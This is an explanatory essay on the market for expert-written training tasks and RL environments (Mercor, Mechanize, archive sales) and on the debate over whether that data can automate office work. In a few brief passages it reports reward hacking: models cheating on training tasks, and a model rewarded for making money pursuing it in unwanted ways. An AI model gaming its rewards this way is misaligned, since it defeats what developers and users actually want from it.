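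Shorter time targets put the quality of the data at risk. One retail expert was writing requests for inventory dashboards that a model couldn't build. Her target time fell from eight hours a task to five and then to three and a half. She switched off the monitoring software, asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot how to write a request they couldn't answer, and had another chatbot make the result sound more human. Data companies forbid this because they sell verified human expertise. Several people Barber and Denain interviewed considered quality control the hardest part of the business and finding experts comparatively easy.

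Other projects end because the model has improved. A worker with a master's degree in linguistics had written three or four rubrics a week for about a year. By late 2025 he was lucky to finish one a week, because the model found the right papers on any obscure theory or Indigenous language he asked about. His colleagues had the same trouble, and the project closed. The improvement may have come partly from their rubrics and partly from better search or a stronger underlying model, but the workers had no way to tell.

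Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, told Dzieza that project-based contract work can extend, pause or end at any time as clients' needs change, and that many complaints came from people who had expected something like a full-time job. By March 2026 workers had filed three class actions against Mercor within six months. Their lawyers argue that the workers are not independent contractors, because the company controls them as an employer would. Surge AI and Scale AI have faced similar suits, and Scale was settling.

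### Pay and prices

Hourly rates vary enormously by field. The figures below come from Dzieza, from PYMNTS and Bloomberg, and from a less authoritative site, AI Productivity.

| Work | Reported pay per hour |
|---|---|
| Law | up to $400 |
| Dermatology | up to $250 |
| Investment banking, for OpenAI | $150 |
| Poetry | $150 |
| Copywriting | from $45 |
| Captions for social media videos | $45 |
| Tagging Instagram videos, for Meta | $21, later $16 |

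A few specialists reportedly make $1,000 an hour, but hours are so irregular that hourly rates are a poor guide to total earnings. AI Productivity reports that Mercor pays out more than $1.5 million a day to over 30,000 active contractors. If that is right, contractors average about $50 a day each, or roughly an hour's work at the copywriter's rate.

The last row of the table was openly disputed. In November 2025 Mercor told thousands of contractors that their project for Meta was ending because of "project scope changes", as Business Insider reported, and then offered them similar work for less. A graphic designer told Dzieza that the job was exactly the same. Mercor argued that the new project had a steadier supply of tasks and let people work more hours. The $16 rate was below the minimum wage in California and several other states.

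Developers' costs are easier to compare per task. Barber and Denain heard from several people that a task costs $200 to $2,000, though an unusually complex software task could cost $20,000. These prices are consistent with the wages. A professional who earns $150 an hour and spends eight hours on a task earns $1,200, and if contractors get two-thirds of the bill, the developer pays $1,800. If the task takes three and a half hours instead, the developer pays about $790. A vendor that has quoted too low a price therefore has a strong reason to shorten the time limit.

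Buying cheap tasks can cost a developer more than it saves. Mechanize estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during reinforcement learning, so a defective task bought for $200 could waste twelve times its price in computing.

Buyers pay for the simulated workplace in addition to the tasks. A simple copy of a website sells for about $20,000, while one interviewee put a faithful copy of a complex product, such as the workplace chat program Slack, at around $300,000. A single copy can support hundreds of tasks. With 300 tasks at $1,000 each, the $300,000 copy and its tasks would cost $600,000 in total, or $2,000 a task. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as a licence that lets the vendor sell to other developers. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter.

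Total spending is harder to estimate. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, but the report doesn't show what the company actually spent. Mercor's accounts provide a firmer lower limit. If 91% of its $614 million came from foundation-model companies, these customers paid one vendor about $560 million in six months. That figure includes testing as well as training data, and excludes all other vendors and developers' in-house work. It is small compared with what the same companies spend on computing.

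### The search for records of real work

An invented company lacks much of the material that accumulates in a real office, so developers would like material from real firms. Those firms are often reluctant to share it. Foody has remarked that Goldman Sachs doesn't love the idea of models that can automate its business, and that developers therefore hire people who used to work at such firms.

In January 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI and Handshake were asking contractors to upload work from past jobs, and wanted the actual documents and spreadsheets, not descriptions of them. OpenAI told contractors to remove confidential and personal information first. Evan Brown, an intellectual-property lawyer, told Wired that a developer doing this takes a great risk because it trusts contractors to decide what is confidential. OpenAI declined to comment. The work may also belong to a former employer,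 such as a bank that owns a merger model built by a former employee, and that employer has no part in the transaction.

Defunct companies are easier to deal with than operating ones. SimpleClosure, which helps startups shut down, has launched Asset Hub, a marketplace where those startups can sell their code, emails and Slack archives. Its chief executive, Dori Yona, described a "gold rush" among AI companies for real-world data, according to beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data*, which carries part of a Forbes report. The archives contain the kind of internal messages that are largely missing from pretraining data.

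Particle.news' *Shuttered Startups Are Selling Slack and Email Archives to Train AI* gives a typical payout of $10,000 to $100,000, though one former chief executive got hundreds of thousands for her company's full archive. SimpleClosure handled nearly 100 deals in a year and recovered over $1 million for founders, according to Futurism's *Whale Fall*. If the total was not much more than $1 million, the average payout was near the bottom of that range. Archives are cheap compared with expert tasks, since $10,000 would buy only five to fifty of them.

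Futurism questions whether a failed business's records are the best preparation for succeeding in business. They could still be useful for learning how people hand over work or chase an invoice, since failed companies do these things much as other companies do. But the records don't come with a rubric, so somebody has to work out which decisions in them were good before a model can be rewarded for making them.

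The employees who wrote the messages mostly have no part in these deals. SimpleClosure removes personally identifiable information before a sale, but privacy advocates say the archives can still expose identifiable workers, and they have urged the US Federal Trade Commission to increase oversight. Removing names seems unlikely to fully solve the problem, because a message about the divorce of the head of sales at a twelve-person startup still identifies that person.

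Some organisations sell data while still in business. Mascarenhas reports in *The One-Year-Old Startup Notching Data Deals For Model Makers* that Protege, a New York startup, arranges access to data that medical labs, production studios and soccer leagues generate in their work. Mercor's move into ordinary companies may also bring it closer to such records, because it builds tests for these customers from their actual workflows. Foody writes that what Mercor learns from businesses and AI developers helps it serve both better, but he doesn't say that one customer's data reaches another. A bank that had refused to give its files to an AI developer would still want to know what Mercor learns and passes on.

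### Secrecy and a breach

Nearly everyone in this industry is bound by a confidentiality agreement. Mercor's contractors are allowed to describe their work only in the broadest terms, and those who discover who the client is aren't allowed to tell even their colleagues. Developers want this secrecy because a list of the tasks they are buying would reveal what their next models are for. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that it also holds down pay, because workers can't ask for what their experience is worth without being able to prove it.

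A vendor that serves several rival developers is also an attractive target. In March 2026, attackers got into Mercor's systems through LiteLLM, widely used software that connects programs to AI models. The breach may have exposed up to four terabytes of internal data and the personal information of contractors, some of whom joined class actions against the company. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected by the compromise and that it had acted promptly to contain the damage.

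Meta suspended its work with Mercor and, according to Zhidongxi, had not resumed it by late July. Outlook Business reported in *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic remained customers. Mercor's revenue roughly doubled between February and June despite the loss of one very large customer.

### Google and Mechanize

In August 2026, Business Insider, citing four people familiar with the talks, reported that Google was negotiating a deal with Mechanize worth more than $1.5 billion. Mechanize had about 35 employees (Dina, 2026, *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*), so the deal would be worth more than $40 million per employee. Earlier that year, it had raised $9.1 million at a $500 million valuation.

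Google wanted to hire some of the staff and license the technology non-exclusively, so Mechanize could keep licensing it to others. Both companies declined to comment, according to the Chinese outlet Bianews in *Google may buy AI coding company Mechanize for over $1.5 billion* (2026). Mechanize's stated long-term goal is to automate all high-value work in the economy. Its investors include Dwarkesh Patel, who argues for the second of the four views, although the company is built on the first.

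Google had completed the hiring by mid-September, according to IT Home's *Google completes talent acquisition of startup Mechanize* (2026). Mechanize's chief executive and co-founder, Tamay Besiroglu, had joined Google DeepMind in August, and more than ten engineers reportedly joined too. Mechanize expected to continue its other business under a new chief executive. The final price is unclear, because IT Home describes the terms as public but gives only the $1.5 billion figure from the earlier talks.

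Google probably paid that much for people who know how to design tasks that models learn from and can't easily cheat on, rather than for finished tasks, which it could have ordered at $2,000 each. The price also reflects Google's particular need, because its models had fallen behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's at writing software. Programs can check much of the work in software, so the deal is weak evidence of what the same skill would be worth in law or accounting.

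## The view that enough examples will automate office work

In a May 2025 interview with Patel, Trenton Bricken said he would expect white-collar work to be automated within five years even if AI progress stalled completely and models stayed uneven, without general intelligence. He reasoned that the work is so valuable, and data on it so easy to collect, that this would happen even if developers had to "hand spoon every single task" to it. Sholto Douglas, interviewed with him, agreed. He said existing algorithms were sufficient given enough of the right kinds of data, and that the cost was trivial next to the salaries at stake.

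This claim is about a bad case in which algorithms stop improving, which neither of them expected. For it to hold, a model must be able to learn every office task from an affordable number of examples, but skills don't have to transfer from one task to another, and models don't have to learn as quickly as people do.

The evidence for this view was narrow in 2025. Douglas said reinforcement learning had conclusively reached expert reliability only in competitive programming and mathematics, and he explained that a model does well wherever it gets good feedback. Work in those two fields is unusually easy to check. Extending the claim to office work means assuming that rubrics and simulated workplaces can provide feedback nearly as good.

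### What counts as data

Patel asked whether Douglas had in mind recordings of everything people do at work, or some reinforcement learning procedure built on them. Douglas described a continuous range, with demonstrations for the model to imitate at one end. Screen recordings would be less tidy than demonstrations but far more plentiful. Douglas said that a developer who could pretrain a model on recordings of every screen in America could then set it very different practice tasks from those possible with only the existing internet.

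At the other end, some tasks are long but have outcomes that are easy to judge. Douglas's example was making money on the internet, which takes a hierarchy of skills but can be checked with a bank balance instead of a 40-line rubric. A website can be judged in similar ways, such as by whether it works, whether it goes down and whether people like it. On this account, the demonstrations and recordings bring the model to the point where it can start learning from results.

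Scoring models on outcomes has its own problems. Douglas acknowledged that a model could pursue a goal as broad as making money in a great many ways nobody wanted. Long tasks also use more computing power for each score. Bricken thought models could rehearse just the hard parts, as people do, and Douglas thought developers could run many attempts in parallel, except where the work has to wait for real-world events, as when a biologist waits for cells to grow. Lending is another exception. It is easy to judge whether the packaging manufacturer repaid its loan, but only after seven years.

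### The versions held by Mechanize and Mercor

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Announcing Mechanize Inc*, proposed simulated workplaces that would "capture the full scope of what people do at their jobs", including long tasks with no clear test of success, coordination with other people, and changes of plan after an interruption. A month later, the three founders wrote in *How to fully automate software engineering* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) that developers would probably start with data from professionals, so that the model sometimes succeeds, and then use reinforcement learning in custom environments. They conceded that this training tended to produce models that were good at the tasks they had practised and poor at others, which they attributed to a shortage of data, not a fault in the algorithms.

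The founders also estimated the size of the shortage in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They note that DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about six years of nonstop work at five minutes each. They estimated that to use as much computing power on reinforcement learning as leading developers use on pretraining, a developer would need tasks that would take a person roughly 10,000 years. They expected that much practice, spread over thousands of varied environments, to produce models that adapt quickly to tasks they have never seen. So they don't share Bricken's assumption that developers may have to teach every task separately.

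Their forecasts are surprisingly long for people with this plan. When the company launched, Erdil told Patel that he expected an AI able to do literally everything a remote worker does in about 2045. Besiroglu expected it about five years sooner. Barnett put full automation 10 to 20 years away, according to the trade site Outsource Accelerator. Besiroglu reasoned that AI had gained roughly one major ability every three years, each after about a thousandfold increase in computing power, and that only three or four more tenfold increases were possible before the cost took up a sizable share of world output. Part of the gap between 2045 and Bricken's five years exists because Erdil was forecasting AI that could do "literally everything", which is harder than doing the main tasks of office jobs. The rest comes from disagreement about whether data is the only thing still missing.

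In October 2025, Brendan Foody of Mercor told the economist Tyler Cowen that people would increasingly do a task once and have AI agents repeat it (*Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, Conversations with Tyler). An investment banker who analyses a new company's files every couple of weeks would instead teach an agent to do it. A customer support worker who found a mistake by the agent would turn it into a training environment, and the agent would then handle that problem whenever it came up. Foody thought that most high-end knowledge workers might be training models within five years, but he expected models to struggle for a very long time with the last quarter of what experts do.

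All of these people have a commercial interest in the argument. Anthropic sells the models that would do the work, Mechanize sells environments to the developers, and Mercor sells experts' tasks. Douglas is also an investor in Mechanize. If the last quarter is as hard to automate as Foody says, Mercor's experts would stay in demand. These interests don't make the argument wrong, but they are a good reason to work through the numbers independently.

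### An illustration of the cost

The following calculation is only an illustration. The US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, O*NET, is the source of the 18,797 tasks in Mercor's map of American work. Suppose a developer buys 1,000 examples of each task and pays $1,000 per example:

18,797 × 1,000 × $1,000 ≈ $19 billion

Barnett and colleagues put American workers' total earnings at around $18 trillion a year, so the examples would cost about 0.1% of one year's wages. The table shows each assumption at ten times and a hundred times its original value. The bottom row gives the total if only one assumption changes. It is the same whichever one changes, because the calculation multiplies the three together.

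| Assumption | Starting value | Ten times higher | A hundred times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 18,797 | 187,970 | 1.9 million |
| Examples per task | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Price per example | $1,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Total, and share of a year's US wages | $19 billion, 0.1% | $188 billion, 1% | $1.9 trillion, 10% |

The argument therefore still holds with a very large error in any one assumption, but not with large errors in all three. If all three are ten times too low, the examples cost slightly more than a year's wages, and if all three are a hundred times too low, they cost more than a thousand years' wages.

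The price is the best known of the three. In *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital talk, Foody gives a range of $50 to $10,000 per task, with $2,000 as an example for law. An average of $100,000 would be well above any reported price.

Computing adds a further cost, which Mechanize estimates at $2,400 per task. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) reaches this figure by assuming five training runs, each with 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens, at the $15 per million tokens that one developer then charged its customers. Adding this cost to every example in the illustration brings the total to about $64 billion, still under 0.4% of wages.

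The wage figure is too high because it covers all work, but the claim is only about office work. According to Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), physical tasks take up at least a third of American working hours. If office work accounts for only half the wage bill, and the developer still pays for the whole catalogue, the original 0.1% becomes 0.2%.

The number of tasks is uncertain because it depends on how finely the work is divided. According to Mercor, O*NET lists 22 tasks for lawyers. One of them is writing and checking legal documents, with six kinds named as examples, including wills, leases and patent applications. Someone who can draft a will may be unable to draft a patent application. If each kind of document needs its own 1,000 examples, this one task becomes at least six. Splitting tasks more finely and buying more examples of each are both responses to not knowing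 how many examples a model needs to handle the full range of work within a task like this.

The argument depends mostly on how many examples are needed, and nobody has a good estimate. In the 2026 talk, Foody reported that Mercor had trained an open Chinese model, GLM 4.7, on 1,800 tasks in simulated workplaces, using about $500,000 of computing. Its score in corporate law rose from 4.7% to 26.6%. If further tasks added points at the same rate, the model would need about 7,000 in total to reach 90%. If each further gain of 22 points instead required ten times as many tasks in total, it would need about 1.4 million. At $2,000 each, the tasks would cost $14 million in the first case and $2.8 billion in the second. The score could also level off well below 90%, however many tasks were added.

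Experts' time could run short before money does. If each example in the illustration takes five hours to make, the whole set would take about 94 million hours. People in Mercor's network worked 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of 2026, and at that rate they would need more than nine years to make the set. A hundred times as many examples would occupy 4.7 million experts full time for a year.

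### Spreading the cost over copies

In the illustration, the developer spends $1 million on examples for each task. Spending that much to teach one junior analyst to write credit memos would be absurd, because an analyst who wrote 2,000 memos over a career would have cost $500 a memo to train, on top of a salary. But every copy of a trained model has the skill, because the copies share the same weights. If they write a million memos between them, training costs $1 a memo.

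This is amortisation, which means spreading a one-off cost over everything it helps to produce. If training costs *F*, running the model costs *c* each time, and the copies do the task *n* times, the average cost is

*F*/*n* + *c*

so a model can be a far slower learner than a person and still be the cheaper one to train, as long as *n* is large enough. Foody gave Cowen this reason for paying poets $150 an hour, since a poet's lessons reach every user of the model. Mercor applies the same logic to its own products. It has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on ready-made datasets that it sells to several developers, so that ten of them don't each have to build the same thing.

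Douglas remarked that universities can afford to have doctoral students mark the work of only a select few. Patel thought a developer should be more willing than a university to pay for teaching, because it can spread the cost over the many copies of its one student, the model. Douglas replied that developers do pay for it, but that in 2025 they were spending much more on computing.

The value of *n* varies widely around the average for all American work. With about 20 tasks per occupation, the spending in the illustration comes to about $20 million per occupation. Mercor charts occupations with annual wage bills from about $500 million to $50 billion. For the smallest of these, $20 million is 4% of a year's wages, which is probably still worth paying. If models need a hundred times as many examples, the cost rises to $2 billion per occupation, which is 4% of a year's wages in the largest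 occupation but four years' wages in the smallest. Developers would then automate the big occupations but not many of the small ones, unless skills carried over from one to another. For knowledge that is useful in only one firm, there is even less work over which to spread the cost.

The developer also earns only what customers pay for the model, not the wages the model saves, and competition between developers could greatly lower the model's price. So a project that is clearly worthwhile for the economy might be a poor investment for the company that pays for the examples.

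### When the tasks change

The calculation assumes a fixed list of tasks, but office work doesn't have one. Mercor itself says that O*NET only "attempts" a comprehensive list. A developer working from it would buy no examples of the tasks it omits.

Automation also changes which tasks make up office work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. They instead turned to what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", which includes monitoring the agents and building tools to keep track of them. Hardly anyone could have written a rubric for this work in 2024, because it barely existed. Anthropic is an extreme case, but people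 at the 58 companies interviewed for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) also said that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. Training a model on last year's tasks therefore prepares it for office work that will change once the model is in use.

One reply is that developers can keep teaching the models new tasks. If a fifth of the tasks changed every year, the illustration's developer would spend about $3.8 billion a year on new examples. Even with a hundred times as many examples per task, it would spend about 2% of the wage bill. Delay seems a more serious problem than cost. Someone has to notice each new task and learn to do it well enough to write a rubric, and people have to do the work in the meantime. Foody accepts this, and envisions workers continually finding the agents' latest mistakes and turning them into training. That would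 still automate an enormous amount of work, but people would remain permanently employed at whatever the models hadn't yet learned.

Erdil and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, give a more ambitious reply. They argue that sufficiently rich and varied environments would teach models to learn on the job, so developers could put them into real workplaces to learn from their own successes and failures. Nobody would then have to keep the list up to date. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay on Patel's website, says developers are betting heavily on this, expecting millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments to produce a general ability to solve problems. Douglas expected learning on the job to start appearing within a year or two of May 2025, and thought the difficulties were more social than technical. Patel was doubtful, because nobody had stopped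 him from using the models in his own work and he had still found that they couldn't learn on the job.

Others think the training only has to automate one occupation, AI research. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* reports the argument that such training could produce a superhuman AI researcher, and that a million copies of it could then work out how to make models learn efficiently from experience.

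Both replies depend on models learning something general, whereas the main attraction of Bricken's version was that it would work even if they never did. Changing tasks are a manageable problem if training in a thousand simulated offices makes a model noticeably quicker to learn in the next one. Otherwise, automation can go no faster than people can write down what the new work is.

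## The view that needing so many examples shows what is missing

Bricken and the founders of Mechanize treat expert examples as a cost that developers can afford. Dwarkesh Patel, however, argues that if developers have to pay hundreds of specialists to prepare a model for a job, the model probably can't learn as people do, since people learn most jobs largely by doing them.

Patel set this out as a dilemma in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. If models will soon learn on the job by themselves, developers gain nothing by teaching them beforehand to use a browser or build financial models in Excel. If models won't, artificial general intelligence (AGI) isn't close. He used AGI to mean AI that can completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, and he expected it in a decade or two. He was arguing against people who expected it within a few years and were also enthusiastic about RL environments.

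Robotics was his clearest example. With very little practice, a person can do useful work with a remote-controlled robot, so the hardware is already good enough for a capable learner. No AI learns that quickly, so developers have to go into a thousand different homes to teach robots to fold laundry and pick up dishes.

### Expert systems and two students

Patel quoted in support the AI researcher Beren Millidge, whose *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) compared the data industry to the expert systems of the 1980s, in which engineers encoded specialists' knowledge as explicit rules. An expert system for lending might have contained the rule "subtract insurance payouts from earnings". Today specialists supply worked examples, and training encodes that knowledge in a model's weights. Millidge inferred that models still lack the "critical core of learning" that AGI would need,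 and thought that covering every human skill in this way would be extremely slow and expensive. He presented this as a judgement from experience, without detailed evidence, and said it had lengthened his forecasts only slightly.

The comparison is more accurate about how much work is needed than about the result. A rule covers only the cases its author thought of, so the lending rule would miss a one-off gain from a lawsuit. A model trained on the insurance example would probably discount the lawsuit gain too, because it learned in pretraining what a one-off gain is. In reinforcement learning, a model can also find methods that no specialist demonstrated.

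In September 2026, Millidge and two other researchers thought an all-round white-collar AI could arrive within one or two years, according to Zhang's *How Far Are We from RSI?*, a Chinese summary of their conversation with Patel. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development.) Millidge still thought AI might excel on every benchmark but never cross the gap between simulation and the real world.

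Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, made a related argument in a November 2025 interview with Patel, *Ilya Sutskever*. He was puzzled that models did well on difficult tests but still made strange mistakes in use. A model asked to fix a bug might introduce a second one, then bring back the first when told about the second.

Sutskever asked Patel to imagine two students. One wants to be the best competitive programmer, practises for 10,000 hours, memorises all the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. Sutskever said that models resemble the first student but are more extreme, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and generate variations on them. In his view, models "generalize dramatically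 worse than people". He also suspected that developers choose training tasks that resemble well-known tests, which would raise test scores more than usefulness.

The analogy shows why a score reached in 100 hours of practice is better evidence of general ability than the same score reached in 10,000. It doesn't show that long practice does any harm, because the students also differ in talent. How badly the heavily drilled student does afterwards is an empirical question, and in mathematics, heavily trained models have done better than the analogy suggests. By August 2026, Patel himself was saying in his interview *Ryan Greenblatt* that models trained intensively on checkable problems could make new breakthroughs, though he hadn't seen them invent anything on the scale of group theory.

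### Counting the data

Patel put numbers on the difference in June 2026, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He estimated that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Someone awake for 15 hours a day would take in about 200 million words in 18 years. He put the training data of leading models in the tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Taking 10 to 100 trillion as the range,

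10 trillion / 200 million = 50,000

100 trillion / 200 million = 500,000

Patel calls the difference "close to a million fold", which would require training on 200 trillion tokens. Tokens are a little shorter than words, so the true ratios are perhaps a quarter lower, but the gap is enormous on any of these figures.

But a person and a model end up knowing different things. Sutskever remarked that a 15-year-old knows much less than a model but somehow knows it more deeply. The model can discuss the tax law of dozens of countries in dozens of languages, and a person would have to read far more than 200 million words to do that. Some of the extra data therefore goes toward breadth, though nobody knows how much.

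Comparing models with human learners is fairer in post-training, because by then the model already has a general education. Patel writes that training a model in each skill takes at least hundreds of experts. A student might practise a textbook problem once or twice, whereas in GRPO the model makes hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task. Mechanize assumes 320 attempts per task in its cost estimate, near the low end of Patel's range.

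At that rate, a model trained on 1,000 credit memos would write 320,000 memos. An analyst who writes 2,000 in a career would need 160 careers to write that many, and most analysts are presumably competent after a few dozen. Another model can grade all these memos, but the training also needs a borrower that the model can lend to repeatedly.

The need for so many examples limits the kinds of work that models can practise. Patel discusses this in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, where he asks why models had been so slow to learn to use ordinary computer programs. Success at a task such as ordering an item on Amazon is easy to check, but a developer can't send a thousand agents through the same checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. For a programming task, the developer can give each agent an identical copy of the code. Developers can also build copies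 of websites, but they can't copy a court case, an election or the founding of a company, each of which happens once and may take years to produce a result. Unlike a person, a learner that needs hundreds of repetitions can't learn from such rare events.

### Evolution and the senses

Counting only the words people meet in one lifetime would be unfair if evolution had given them the equivalent of pretraining. Patel replies that the human genome is too small to hold what a trained network holds, putting it at 3 gigabytes, against terabytes for a leading model. The genome actually holds even less, about 0.75 gigabytes, because each of its three billion letters carries two bits. He thinks evolution more likely supplied good settings for learning and good loss functions, which define what the brain tries to improve at, and that people acquire the rest during their lives.

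The genome is too small to hold as much knowledge as a model's weights, but people could still inherit a way of learning that takes very little space to encode. That would support Patel's claim that models lack something, though the missing piece might be small. The 50,000-fold gap in data is therefore a poor guide to how long researchers will take to close it.

Sutskever accepted that evolution explains some abilities. Patel often notes that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, but Sutskever thought his own ability to recognise cars was already good enough for driving when he was five. Our ancestors needed good vision and movement for many millions of years, so driving and robotics are weak evidence about how well people learn in general. Mathematics and programming are better evidence because they are too recent for evolution to have prepared people specifically for them. People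 learn them anyway, which suggested to Sutskever that people simply have better machine learning than AI models do.

Sutskever thought part of the explanation might be a value function, an internal sense of how well things are going before the result is known. A learner driver can tell at once that a turn was clumsy, whereas a model trained with the simplest form of reinforcement learning gets no feedback until the final score. He expected value functions to make training more efficient, but said developers could achieve the same results more slowly without them. He thought the more basic problem was that models generalise worse than people. He declined to discuss his ideas for fixing this, but regarded people as proof that a solution exists.

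Patel also replies to the evolutionary objection that evolution can't explain why later skills take so much data. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, but a pretrained model does. This comparison avoids much of the unfairness in the word counts because both the person and the model are already educated. However, it applies only to lasting changes in the weights. Models can learn quickly from what they read within a session. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told Patel that a model can understand a large body of code in an hour about as well as a person does after a few weeks. Its understanding then levels off well below that of someone who has worked on the code for two years.

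Another objection is that people learn from much more than words. Patel estimates that everything a person sees, hears and feels by adulthood would amount to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. At 100 billion, a model's training data would be 100 to 1,000 times as large as a person's, rather than 50,000 to 500,000 times.

Patel answers that blind and deaf people are as intelligent as anyone else, so the extra data can't be what makes people good learners. Each group lacks only one source of data, and a blind child still learns what a cup is by holding one. But vision probably supplies most of the data. If it supplies 99%, a blind person learns from about a billion tokens, and the ratio returns to roughly 10,000 to 100,000. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. This is less convincing, because signing is also language, and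 a child in a signing family may see about as much language as other children hear.

### Would a bigger model close the gap?

Larger models need less data to reach the same accuracy. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses (the connections between nerve cells), while Patel estimates that leading models have roughly 5 trillion parameters, or weights. If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, the brain is about twenty times larger than such a model, and its size might explain why it learns from so little data.

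Patel tests this idea with a formula from DeepMind's Chinchilla paper of 2022, which measured how pretraining improves with scale:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ

Here *L* is the model's average loss on text it wasn't trained on, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because text is never completely predictable. *A*, *B*, *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the results, with *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28. The question is how far *D* could fall without increasing the loss if *N* became infinite.

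1. The computing needed for pretraining is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*. On a fixed budget, 1% more parameters means about 1% less data.
2. At the best split of the budget, this exchange makes no difference to the loss. The extra parameters reduce the parameter term by *a*% of its value, and the lost data increases the data term by *b*% of its value. Setting the two changes equal gives *a* × *A*/*N*ᵃ = *b* × *B*/*D*ᵇ.
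3. The parameter term is therefore *b*/*a*, or 0.82, times the data term. Together they equal 1 + *b*/*a*, or 1.82, times the data term.
4. With infinite parameters, the parameter term disappears. The loss stays the same if the data term grows to 1.82 times its old value.
5. Dividing *D* by some number *k* multiplies the data term by *k*ᵇ. Setting *k*ᵇ equal to 1 + *b*/*a* gives

*k* = (1 + *b*/*a*)^(1/*b*) = 1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

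An infinitely large model would thus need about 8.5 times less data, which Patel rounds to ten. The table adds two more cases calculated from the same formula. Developers often use a smaller model and more data than the best split, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Such a model has more to gain from extra parameters.

| Change | Reduction in data needed |
|---|---|
| Twenty times more parameters, starting from the best split | 4.5 times |
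| Infinite parameters, starting from the best split | 8.5 times |
| Infinite parameters, starting from a model trained on ten times the recommended data | 29 times |
| *For comparison: the gap in words between a leading model and a person* | *50,000 to 500,000 times* |

Sutskever suggested that nerve cells may do more computing than people think, which would make the brain effectively larger still. But under this formula, no increase in size would be enough. Patel concludes that humans are on a different scaling curve.

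He adds that other constants would give a similar result. This is true of values close to Chinchilla's, but the factor rises steeply as *b* falls. If *a* and *b* were both 0.1, the factor would be 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. The calculation also extends the formula to infinite model size, far beyond any model DeepMind trained.

More importantly, the formula only describes pretraining on a broad collection of text. It treats every token as equally useful, so it can't be used to estimate how much better data would help. Unlike a model in pretraining, a person also chooses what to read next and asks about whatever was unclear. Loss on general text also doesn't measure how many example credit memos a trained model needs. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 was much better than smaller models at picking up a task from a few examples in its prompt, an ability the formula doesn't include. The calculation is a good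 reason to doubt that size alone explains human learning, but it doesn't identify what does or show how quickly a large pretrained model could learn a new job.

### Is teaching in advance really pointless?

Even a model that learned as well as a person might be worth teaching in advance. Suppose it could learn to write credit memos at a new bank in a week, for $2,000 in computing and staff time. Repeating this at 1,000 banks would cost $2 million, twice what the developer in the earlier illustration spent on examples of one task, and each bank would get poor memos for a week. The developer could avoid the repetition by passing on what the model learned at the first bank to the others, but the first bank might well object.

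In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel accepted this argument for common tools such as browsers. But he replied that people underestimate how many job skills are specific to one company, and that models had no efficient way to learn those.

His concession weakens the dilemma. A firm might send even a brilliant graduate on an Excel course, so the fact that developers teach common skills in advance is poor evidence that their models can't learn. The amount of teaching is better evidence, because a brilliant graduate wouldn't need hundreds of instructors and hundreds of attempts at every exercise.

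Developers may also buy examples because they need them now. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that learning on the job was probably "not as difficult as it seems", and Douglas later predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Yet at about the same time, Anthropic was reportedly discussing heavy spending on RL environments. Patel would find this combination puzzling, but a company that expects models to learn much better in a year or two can still earn a great deal until then from one that can already use Excel.

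The dilemma leaves out the possibility that teaching in advance might produce the capable learner. Greenblatt argued to Patel that developers could build many environments in which a model has to work out an unfamiliar situation and adapt quickly to feedback. He expected that a model trained on enough of them could join the chipmaker TSMC and learn to be an engineer there, even with no TSMC tasks in its training. Patel thought this depended on how well skills carry over from checkable work to work such as persuading a president, and said that only evidence would settle it.

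By June 2026, Patel's own view had moved in this direction. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he writes that reinforcement learning has made agents competent enough to start getting real experience, much as pretraining made models competent enough for reinforcement learning. On this view, the practice tasks are a step towards learning on the job. He still thinks they won't be enough on their own, because a model eventually has to store what it learned at work in its weights, and changing the weights takes a lot of data.

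The other reply to the dilemma is that a model only has to automate AI research, after which copies of it could discover how to learn efficiently. In 2025 Patel thought it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people had worked on for most of a century. He also argued that automating AI research doesn't require teaching a model to make a consultant's slides, so developers who buy such tasks must expect models to keep generalising poorly. These purchases are weak evidence of what developers expect, because developers also have customers who will pay for slides.

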